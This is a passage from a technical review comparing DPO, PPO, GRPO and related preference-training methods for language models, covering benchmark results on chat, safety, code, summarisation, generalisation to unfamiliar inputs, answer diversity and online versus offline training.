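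A reward model that was not used in training gave the SFT model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 at all three values of β the team tried, so a badly chosen β doesn't explain why it scored lower than PPO. However, PPO got more training, making five passes through the prompts while DPO made two through the pairs, and the team kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data.

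DPO also depended more on having the full dataset. When the team trained on only one subset of the helpfulness pairs, PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, barely above the SFT model. This fits the argument that DPO needs broader coverage, though PPO lost more points.

A comparison of PPO and DPO can be nearly worthless if the scorer is the reward model that PPO was trained on. Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. Their PPO model scored 2.51 and their DPO model 1.50, from a starting point of 0.94, but the scores came from the same reward model that PPO was trained to maximize. That reward model agreed with human choices on only 73% of held-out dialogue pairs, so PPO could raise its score considerably without giving better answers. On forum-post summaries, where the reward model agreed with human choices 78%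 of the time, PPO's lead was smaller, at 3.46 to 2.91.

### Safety

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on SafeRLHF. In their main results for Llama-2-7B, PPO was slightly safer than DPO and much more helpful. Results for the original Llama 7B were similar. PPO's answers were safe 98.6% of the time and DPO's 93.1%, and their helpfulness scores were 0.66 and −2.70 respectively.

The Llama-2-7B comparison isn't like for like. Its DPO model had learned without the pairs in which both answers were safe, and those were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided which answer was marked as chosen. Fortunately, the team also ran PPO on the filtered versions of the dataset:

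| Training pairs | DPO: safe answers (%) | PPO: safe answers (%) | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8 | 99.5 | −1.62 | 1.69 |
| Without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8 | 92.6 | 2.46 | 5.88 |
| Also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8 | 94.9 | −2.86 | −8.04 |

PPO leads on both measures in the top two rows, even though DPO had an extra round of SFT on safe answers and the PPO run on all the pairs did not. DPO leads on both measures in the bottom row, where PPO learned to refuse too often. A developer who wants a helpful model wouldn't choose that dataset, so this result doesn't cancel PPO's advantage. PPO's lead in safety shrinks from 28 points to 12 when the pairs with two unsafe answers are removed, which suggests that much of the lead arises because PPO handles poor pairs better.

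### Code

PPO's largest wins over DPO are in programming, but the reward there came from running each program, so these experiments don't test how well a method learns human preferences. For the APPS problems, Xu and colleagues also used test results to train iterative DPO. They sampled five programs for each problem and paired those that passed the tests with those that failed. When none of the five passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

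The table gives the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved:

| Model | Difficulty | SFT (%) | Iterative DPO (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
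| CodeLlama-34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but neither method improved on the SFT model at 7 billion parameters. PPO's gain grew with model size. One likely reason is that a weak model rarely writes a program that passes every test, so PPO has few successes to learn from.

DPO's results depended far more on the starting model than PPO's did. In a separate test on CodeLlama-13B, DPO averaged 12.8% across the APPS problems when it started from the SFT model, but 0.24% from the model before SFT. PPO averaged 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively.

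On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, each model generates a thousand programs per problem, screens them on the public tests and submits ten for the hidden tests. With CodeLlama-34B, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. PPO's score beat the previous record of 16.4%, held by AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from 2022.

DPO scored zero because training broke the model. It could solve 15% of the problems beforehand, but after one pass through stored pairs of correct and incorrect programs, it wrote meaningless fragments. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem can share much of their text and very few programs are acceptable. The comparison shows that plain DPO can fail completely on code, but it may overstate how far a careful DPO run would trail PPO, because it leaves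 out the usual fix of adding an SFT term. Iterative DPO, which still did worse than SFT, is a more informative comparison with PPO.

### The same model and data for both methods

The most careful of the 2024 comparisons is by Ivison and colleagues, who trained Tülu 2 13B both ways on five preference datasets. They tuned both methods in pilot runs, trying three values of β and three learning rates for DPO and four KL penalty strengths for PPO. PPO's reward model learned from exactly the pairs that DPO used, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, so a positive number means that PPO did better:

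| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
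| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean of the five | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO has the higher average on every dataset, but a single dataset can account for most of the average difference on a particular skill. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to have favoured toxic answers. Training on that data reduced safety less with PPO than with DPO, though PPO's score of 79.4 was still well below the SFT model's 91.8. On the other four datasets, DPO led in safety by an average of 0.2 points. Similarly, Nectar accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning and most of its deficit in truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO was more truthful than DPO.

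Coding is the only skill in which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. On average across the datasets, DPO lowered this to 43.5 and PPO raised it to 46.4, so more than half of PPO's lead comes from DPO's drop below the SFT model. In reasoning, the team noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, which may explain some of their advantage. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points on average.

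Better data raised scores much more than switching from DPO to PPO. Training DPO on UltraFeedback instead of StackExchange raised its average by 4.3 points, about six times PPO's mean lead over DPO. DPO trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, while PPO averaged at most 58.7 when trained on any of the other four datasets.

DPO users could also train on more data than the equal-data comparison allowed. To save computation, the team cut the three largest datasets to about 61,000 pairs each. In their earlier test of datasets, DPO on the larger versions averaged slightly higher than PPO on the reduced ones: 57.8 versus 57.3 with StackExchange, 58.1 versus 57.9 with Anthropic's data, and 59.2 versus 58.7 with Nectar. More pairs might have helped PPO's reward models too, but the team didn't test that for each dataset.

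Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average lead over DPO, 0.7 points, is statistically significant, but it is close to the variation one might expect between two runs of the same method. They give two average scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what they describe as the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, a difference of 0.5 points. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much of any single result is noise.

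The team also ran both methods on Llama 3 8B, with the settings they had chosen for the older model. PPO averaged 64.9 and DPO 64.1. One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better here, but the paper's own results show the reverse. Most of PPO's lead came from instruction following, where it scored 56.0 to DPO's 50.4. DPO again scored higher on truthfulness, by 1.8 points.

UltraFeedback draws its prompts from many sources, yet it gave PPO as large an average lead over DPO as any of the five datasets did. Raheja and Pochhi's claim that PPO outperforms DPO when the preference data lack diversity therefore doesn't describe these datasets, though it may hold in extreme cases, such as the helpfulness subset above.

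### Reasoning before chatting

In 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on somewhat newer models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used SFT to train each model in two forms, one that answered directly and one that wrote out its reasoning first. They then applied DPO, PPO and GRPO to each of the eight resulting models, using the same reward model and about 7,500 prompts from real users.

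PPO beat DPO from all eight starting points, by 1.9 to 5.5 points on the average of seven benchmarks. GRPO beat DPO by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Averages over the eight starting points show where the gains came from:

| Test | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (three benchmarks) | 15.7 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Creative writing | 71.9 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 63.9 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
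| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 42.7 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 60.1 | 58.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 |

PPO's lead over DPO is mostly in chat. The two methods scored nearly the same in mathematics, and DPO scored almost five points higher on IFEval. Language models judged the chat tests. People rated some answers, but only to compare GRPO models with and without reasoning and a larger Llama model, so no human ratings support the ranking of DPO and PPO.

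The settings may explain part of the pattern. Bhaskar and colleagues set the strength of the KL penalty to 0.001 for PPO and GRPO. At that strength, a log-ratio of 100 lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, while the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 13.6, so the penalty did almost nothing to keep the policy near its starting point. DPO had a β of 0.1 and learned from answers that the team sampled once, before training. The two settings aren't on the same scale, but DPO's scores suggest that it moved less, since it gained less on chat and lost less on IFEval. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one on film reviews in 2023, would show whether PPO gets better results than DPO when both move equally far from the starting policy.

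Letting the model reason before answering improved results about as much as switching from DPO to PPO. Reasoning raised DPO's average by 1.8 to 3.7 points. Among models that answered directly, the switch to PPO added 2.0 to 5.5 points.

The ranking was less stable when the team skipped SFT and trained the base models directly. Without reasoning, PPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 3.4 to 23.2, while DPO raised it to 6.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised the average from 11.9 to 21.6, while PPO lowered it to 8.3. When the models reasoned first, PPO again did better than DPO on Llama and worse on Qwen. GRPO improved both models and did best on each. Since the team didn't tune their settings extensively, a swing this large probably reflects which runs happened to work more than differences between the methods.

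Two comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to PPO. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on forum posts, the DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 46 points higher than the PPO version, which scored below its own SFT model. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO was among the top performers on factual accuracy, which is consistent with the Tülu 2 results, where DPO usually led in truthfulness.

### Where each method leads

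DPO and PPO differed most in runs where one of them failed outright, as DPO did on CodeContests and PPO did on forum posts in 2026. When both improved on the SFT model, they usually scored within a few points of each other, except on tests where a language model judged the answers.

| Task | Which method leads | By how much | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising forum posts | DPO | 4 points of win rate in 2023, 46 in 2026 | Little sign of PPO tuning in 2023; PPO fell below SFT in 2026 |
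| Dialogue and chat | PPO | 42% of comparisons to 30% in Xu and colleagues; 7.4 points in Bhaskar and colleagues | Small sample in 2024; very weak KL penalty for PPO in 2025 |
| Competitive programming | PPO | 22.4% to 3.2% for iterative DPO and 0% for DPO | No repaired version of DPO |
| General coding | PPO | 2.9 points in Ivison and colleagues | Over half the gap is ability that DPO lost |
| Reasoning and mathematics | PPO, narrowly | 1.3 points in Ivison and colleagues; 0.5 in Bhaskar and colleagues | Depends on one dataset in 2024; within likely noise in 2025 |
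| Safety | PPO on poor data, neither on good data | 12 to 28 points on SafeRLHF; under 1 point on four of five general datasets | Strongly affected by which pairs developers remove |
| Truthfulness | DPO | 2.5 points in Ivison and colleagues | PPO leads by 2.2 on the best dataset |
| Obeying explicit instructions | DPO | 4.7 points on IFEval in Bhaskar and colleagues | DPO may simply have changed the model less |

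## How each method does on unfamiliar inputs

The claim that DPO generalises better goes back to one small experiment. Rafailov and colleagues tested their DPO and PPO summarisers, trained on Reddit posts, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-written one in the dataset, using the same prompt as for Reddit but with "forum post" changed to "news article".

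| Sampling temperature | DPO win rate on news | PPO win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

At temperature 0, DPO's win rate fell from about 61% on forum posts to 36% on news, a drop of 25 points. PPO's fell 31 points, from about 57% to 26%, so DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10. Both models lost to the human summary on most news articles.

Rafailov and colleagues treated this only as initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO. They considered the result notable because PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO did not use. The test covers one distribution shift and one 6-billion-parameter model, and there is little sign that the PPO run was tuned. It also leaves out the SFT model, so it can't show how much either method improved performance on news.

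### The same shift on a newer model

In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the move from Reddit posts to news articles with Llama-3.1-8B. As the first section showed, DPO and PPO ended up nearly equal at summarising news, even though their generalisation gaps were 47 points apart. The scores from before preference training, and GRPO's, help to explain this:

| Training, on forum posts only | Win rate on forum posts (%) | Win rate on news (%) |
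|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 |

DPO, PPO and GRPO all improved on the SFT model by 22 to 24 points on news. On forum posts, the task they trained on, DPO gained 30 points, GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15. The gap between forum post and news scores therefore makes DPO look worse because it improved on forum posts, and PPO look better because it declined on them. DPO's and PPO's gaps differ by 47 points, and nearly 46 of those come from forum posts.

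Karouzos and colleagues interpret DPO's result as over-specialisation. DPO keeps strengthening whatever separates good Reddit summaries from bad ones in its fixed set of pairs, including features specific to Reddit, whereas PPO and GRPO learn from new answers generated during training. This may explain why DPO gained less on news than on forum posts. DPO's news score still matches those of the other methods, so the specialisation did no visible harm.

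The team attributes PPO's result partly to forgetting caused by PPO's instability, not to any general skill at summarising. But forgetting alone wouldn't raise the news score by 24 points. GRPO gained almost as much on news without losing anything on forum posts, so PPO's drop on forum posts looks more like a fault in the run than a consequence of generalising. The team lists only one PPO configuration, and better settings might have avoided the problem.

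### Adding news to the supervised stage

The pattern did not hold on the second model, OLMo-3-7B. When it was trained only on forum posts, DPO's gap was about −1 point, PPO's was 6.5 and GRPO's was 8.3, so DPO went from having the largest gap to the smallest. Here too the gaps are a poor measure of quality. PPO reached 41.7% on news and GRPO 42.8%, barely above the base model's 39.1%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tried adding human-written news summaries to the SFT stage, while the preference pairs still came only from forum posts. This suits a developer who has example answers for a new domain but no preference labels. The table gives win rates on news:

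| Model | SFT data | DPO (%) | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Forum posts and news | 68.50 | 58.10 | 60.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News only | 56.82 | 60.14 | 63.09 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Forum posts and news | 66.90 | 42.92 | 55.87 |
| OLMo-3-7B | News only | 60.40 | 43.00 | 52.14 |

DPO after SFT on both kinds of text gave the best news score for each model. Its gaps in those two runs were 19 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 3 for PPO. Choosing the method with the smaller gap would therefore have produced the worse news summariser, by 10 points on Llama and 24 on OLMo.

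DPO did worst of the three methods on Llama when SFT used only news, probably because the Reddit pairs were then unlike anything the starting model would write. Adding a round of SFT on forum posts just before DPO raised the news score from 56.82% to 65.56% and the forum score from 67.83% to 91.88%. This fits the earlier advice to fine-tune on the chosen answers before running DPO.

In all three PPO runs on human-written data, OLMo's news score stayed within four points of the base model's, so OLMo may have learned very little from PPO. If so, these results would be a poor test of how well PPO generalises when training succeeds.

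### Cooking questions and harmful requests

Karouzos and colleagues tested two other shifts. In one, they trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and then tested them on questions from a cooking forum. The change of subject made little difference, with every method scoring within about eight points of its engineering result. DPO beat the human answer on 61.45% of cooking questions, compared with 60.08% for SFT. PPO and GRPO often scored a few points higher on cooking than on engineering, but so did the Llama base model, by 6.78 points.

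The judge may have missed some of the difference. When one user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the engineering-trained DPO model replied mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire, and the standard judge counted answers like this as helpful. When the team told the judge to mark down engineering jargon and look for a cook's style, DPO's win rate on cooking fell to 57.62%. The team published this check for SFT and DPO only, so it doesn't show whether PPO-trained models also answer this way.

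The other shift was in safety. Models learned from preferences about cybercrime requests and then faced requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. For OLMo, with examples from both categories in the SFT stage, the results were:

| Method | Safe on cybercrime (%) | Safe on violence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
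| Base model | 35.94 | 48.22 | −12.28 |
| DPO | 82.72 | 65.65 | 17.07 |
| PPO | 36.60 | 49.54 | −12.94 |
| GRPO | 44.95 | 42.54 | 2.41 |

PPO has the most favourable gap because it barely changed the model. DPO has the least favourable gap but is by far the safest on both kinds of request. Even so, one in three of its replies on violence is unsafe, which would be unacceptable in most products.

DPO could also undo a model's existing safety. OLMo responded safely to 95.64% of the violence requests after SFT on safe replies written by a larger model. Running DPO on pairs built from the same replies cut this to 63.14%, and cut the cybercrime score from 99.78% to 74.52%. Scores stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO, which used the same material. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can overwrite what SFT taught because its loss depends only on the contrast between two answers. Likelihood displacement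 could also explain the drop.

### Preferences from the new domain

The choice of method mattered less than whether the training data came from the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues created such data without human labels by having Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct summarize news articles, then marking its summaries as chosen and the dataset's human-written ones as rejected. After training on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on news was 78.50% with DPO and 80.19% with GRPO. Plain SFT on the larger model's summaries did best, at 83.37%.

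Some of this gain could have come from the larger model's better writing rather than from the news articles. To check, the team had the same model write synthetic summaries of forum posts. DPO's news score was 58.09% with the original forum pairs, 62.88% with synthetic forum pairs and 78.50% with synthetic news pairs. Better writing therefore accounts for about 4.8 points of the gain, and switching from forum posts to news accounts for about 15.6. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked nearly as well, giving 77.08% with DPO and 83.68% with SFT.

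However, the size of the gain depends on the judge. GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's summary to the human one in 96.5% of a sample of pairs, and the test compared each trained model's summaries with the same kind of human summary. A model that learned to imitate the larger model's style would therefore score highly, whether or not readers preferred its summaries.

Karouzos and colleagues warn that larger frontier models may generalise differently or be less prone to forgetting. Their models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the other models in this section are no larger.

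### Five qualities instead of one win rate

Janiak and colleagues scored five qualities separately, because a single win rate can't show whether an answer won for being accurate, safe or short. They started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on general instructions, and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mix of general and safety preferences. For every quality except diversity, which was measured automatically, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. A separate classifier checked the factual accuracy of summaries.

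There were three unfamiliar test sets: AlpacaEval's general instructions, instructions with several steps, and Reddit summaries, which made up almost none of the training data. Two more sets of harmful requests supplied the safety and proactivity scores that accompany the first two. Proactivity here means that a model refusing a harmful request also offers safe advice or an alternative. At temperature 1, the scores out of 100 were:

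| Quality | General: DPO | General: PPO | Multi-step: DPO | Multi-step: PPO | Summaries: DPO | Summaries: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 66.2 | 58.9 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Conciseness | 25.6 | 56.1 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Diversity | 52.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 39.4 | 41.6 |
| Proactivity | 63.2 | 46.1 | 74.7 | 32.8 | – | – |
| Safety | 91.7 | 86.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 | – | – |
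| Average | 59.8 | 60.2 | 67.3 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

DPO was more factual than PPO on both kinds of unfamiliar instruction, by 7 and 10 points, although PPO had been slightly ahead on familiar ones. Both methods were much safer than SFT, which complied with 58% of the harmful requests in one set and 91% in the other. DPO complied with 11% and 2.4%, and PPO with 18% and 2%. KTO and ORPO still complied with about a third or more of the second set.

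DPO's proactivity was high and its conciseness low because it wrote long answers. Long answers leave room for advice after a refusal, but they are a nuisance when someone asks a simple question. Janiak and colleagues judge that PPO best balanced proactivity and conciseness, but a developer who cares mainly about helpful refusals could reasonably prefer DPO.

The team also averaged the generalisation gaps over the qualities (smaller is better):

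| Test set | DPO, temperature 0.1 | PPO, temperature 0.1 | DPO, temperature 1 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 13.8 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Multi-step instructions | 7.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Reddit summaries | −5.0 | −1.6 | −2.3 | 4.0 |

Measured by the gaps, PPO does better on general instructions and DPO does better on summaries, while the winner on multi-step instructions depends on the temperature. On the scores themselves, PPO's advantage on general instructions shrinks to less than half a point, and PPO is also slightly ahead on summaries. DPO leads by 5 points on multi-step instructions.

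On conciseness, DPO scored 43.1 and PPO 62.1 for familiar instructions, but both scored about 53 for summaries, the unfamiliar task. Judged by the change in score, DPO appears to have generalised very well and PPO badly, even though their scores on summaries were about the same.

The test sets also differ in how closely their prompts resemble the SFT prompts. On Janiak and colleagues' measure of similarity, the familiar test set scored 0.134, AlpacaEval 0.079 and Reddit summaries 0.023. The multi-step instructions scored 0.150; they are harder than the training prompts but cover similar subjects. DPO's clearest overall lead therefore came on harder but familiar prompts. On the Reddit summaries, the least familiar prompts, the two methods were within about two points of each other on every quality.

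The reliability of these scores depends on the judge model. Three experts agreed with it 81% of the time overall, 98% on safety and 78% on factuality, but only 63% on conciseness, where PPO has its largest lead. The experts rated answers from four other models, most of them much larger than LLaMA-7B and one of them the judge itself, so agreement on LLaMA-7B's answers could be lower. The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2 but left PPO out.

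### Ranking unfamiliar answers

Another line of evidence concerns the scores that each method learns from the preference pairs. PPO has its reward model and DPO its implicit reward, and either can rank two answers to a new prompt. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared how often each ranked the chosen answer first. They used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, trained each on one preference dataset, and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the three models, the accuracies were:

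| Training data | Familiar pairs: implicit reward (%) | Familiar pairs: reward model (%) | Unfamiliar pairs: implicit reward (%) | Unfamiliar pairs: reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Neither DPO nor the reward model had an advantage on familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs, the reward model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and its average was higher for all nine combinations of model and training data. Lin and colleagues report an average difference of 3 points and a maximum of 7.

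Those datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so the team also changed one at a time, using Gemma-2B. They trained on pairs of Reddit summaries and tested on pairs of news summaries. They then kept UltraFeedback's prompts and tested on answers from newer Llama 3 models. The reward model was more accurate in both cases. The original DPO paper also tested the shift from Reddit to news summaries, but there the DPO policy did better than PPO.

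The two results can both be right, because ranking other models' summaries and writing good ones are different tasks. After training, neither DPO's implicit reward nor PPO's reward model is used to answer users. The reward model's advantage helps when developers have new prompts without labels, because it can label answers to those prompts for further training. Lin and colleagues tested this by running two more rounds of DPO on new prompts. Gemma-2B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was then 13.86% when the reward model labelled the answers and 11.13% when the implicit reward did.

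There were exceptions when Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the reward model on two of the five other datasets. On RewardBench, the test of reward models described earlier, the implicit reward scored 60.1 and the reward model 56.3. With the other two training sets, the reward model scored 6 to 7 points higher than the implicit reward on RewardBench.

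Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward lost about 13 points of accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and the reward model lost about 10, so most of the loss is common to both. These figures support a milder claim than the one in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which states without qualification that DPO's implicit reward generalises poorly.

### PPO against imitation

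Evidence that PPO generalises well often comes from comparing it with SFT. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news. For instruction following, they tested existing AlpacaFarm models on AlpacaEval and on multi-step instructions, two test sets that Janiak and colleagues later used. PPO beat SFT on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, most clearly when the test inputs differed greatly from the training data. Kirk and colleagues describe the results for the generalisation gap and head-to-head comparisons as more nuanced.

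They did not test DPO. Their results do not show that PPO generalises better than DPO, because DPO also learns from rejected answers, which SFT does not use. In the later experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO beat its SFT model on news by almost as much as PPO did.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT may also depend partly on the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of SFT's apparent memorising to training sets that repeat the same fixed prompt. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on new versions of decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalises to new mixtures of problems if each solution method they need was common enough in training. DPO also relies on stored data, so varied prompts may help it too, but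 that is an extrapolation.

### Answer diversity

A model can win more comparisons on unfamiliar inputs by settling on one safe way of answering. That is fine for summarising news but a drawback for fiction or brainstorming. Kirk and colleagues measured how varied a model's answers were by sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. They compared the answers' wording, their meaning (using the similarity of numerical representations of the text) and their logic (using how often sentences contradicted or implied each other).

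Kirk and colleagues found that PPO's answers to any one prompt were much less varied than SFT's. When they compared one answer per prompt across different prompts, PPO's were again less varied on some measures, though by a smaller margin. This means PPO tended to write in a similar way whatever the question.

Karouzos and colleagues used the same procedure on news summaries from Llama-3.1-8B and included DPO. The table gives diversity of meaning, where a higher number means more varied answers:

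| Training data | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on forum posts and news, preferences on forum posts | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With only forum posts, DPO and PPO both lost about half of the SFT model's diversity, and PPO lost slightly more. PPO's wording was also less varied, at 0.63 to DPO's 0.75. Karouzos and colleagues write that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. That fits GRPO throughout, but it fits PPO mainly on the synthetic data, where DPO and SFT outputs had almost no variety.

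Training on synthetic data gave the best win rates, which makes it easy to overlook that the summaries became less varied. Summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and went on to report what "the author" argued or described. About 10% of the summaries followed this template, close to the rate of the larger model that wrote the training data, compared with 0.2% for human summaries and for models trained on forum posts. The judge did not penalize the repetition because it was shown one summary at a time and each was fluent.

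DPO and PPO differed less on LLaMA-7B, by about two points at most on Janiak and colleagues' combined measure. They found that every method except ORPO reduced diversity of meaning compared with SFT. Reinforcement learning without human preferences can also reduce diversity. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that SFT and reinforcement learning both made answers less varied in reasoning models with 7 billion parameters, and that reinforcement learning had a much larger effect.

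## How much of the difference comes from fresh answers

PPO uses a different loss from DPO, and it trains on answers that the policy has just written. When a PPO model beats a DPO model, either difference could be the reason. To separate them, researchers can keep the loss fixed and change only how old the answers are, or compare two losses on equally fresh answers. Most of these experiments suggest that fresh answers matter more than the loss. However, few of them include PPO itself, so much of the evidence comes from similar methods such as GRPO.

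### DPO on fresh answers

Nothing in the DPO loss requires stored answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out online DPO as a loop:

1. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The policy takes a training step on these pairs with the DPO loss.
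5. The loop starts again with new answers.

If four answers to the onion question score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, online DPO trains on only the first and last, whereas GRPO would use all four.

The main choice is how often to refresh the model that writes the answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this with a number *s*, the training steps between refreshes:

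| Version | When the generating model is refreshed |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never |
| Iterative DPO | After each pass through the prompts |
| Semi-online DPO | Every *s* steps, for example every 5, 10 or 100 |
| Online DPO | Every step (*s* = 1) |

All the versions of DPO that refresh their answers need a scorer, but none needs PPO's value model. The main extra work is generating the answers, and a longer interval *s* between refreshes makes that easier to organise. With 64 prompts per step and *s* at 100, developers can generate answers to 6,400 prompts in parallel, on separate machines, while training continues. At *s* = 1, each step has to wait for its own answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and 8 more for generation.

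*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds in which people label the new answers between one deployed model and the next. People can't label by hand at every training step, so in a fast loop the labels come from a reward model, another language model or a program that checks the answer. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model's labels help even when it has learned from the same pairs that offline DPO would use, so that its labels add no new human judgement.

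### Testing the explanations

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied this gap. They used the IPO loss for every main run and changed only the source of the answers. In place of human judges, they used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public datasets. Offline IPO trained the policy directly on those labels. Online IPO first used the labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged pairs of fresh answers from the policy.

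At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave the higher win rate, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was clear on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. The offline runs had the advantage of a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed set of hyperparameters.

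The team then tested five possible reasons:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of answer | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than SFT |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked stored pairs better but wrote worse answers |
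| The contrastive loss is at fault | Imitate the better answer in each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy trains on the same data at the same points. Shuffling the pairs changes only their timing, yet it removed most of the benefit of online training. The policy benefited from feedback on the answers it was likely to give at that point in training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is a good sign for semi-online methods.

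Timing mattered less under the imitation loss, where shuffled data worked about as well as live data. Some of the sensitivity to timing is therefore specific to losses that compare two answers.

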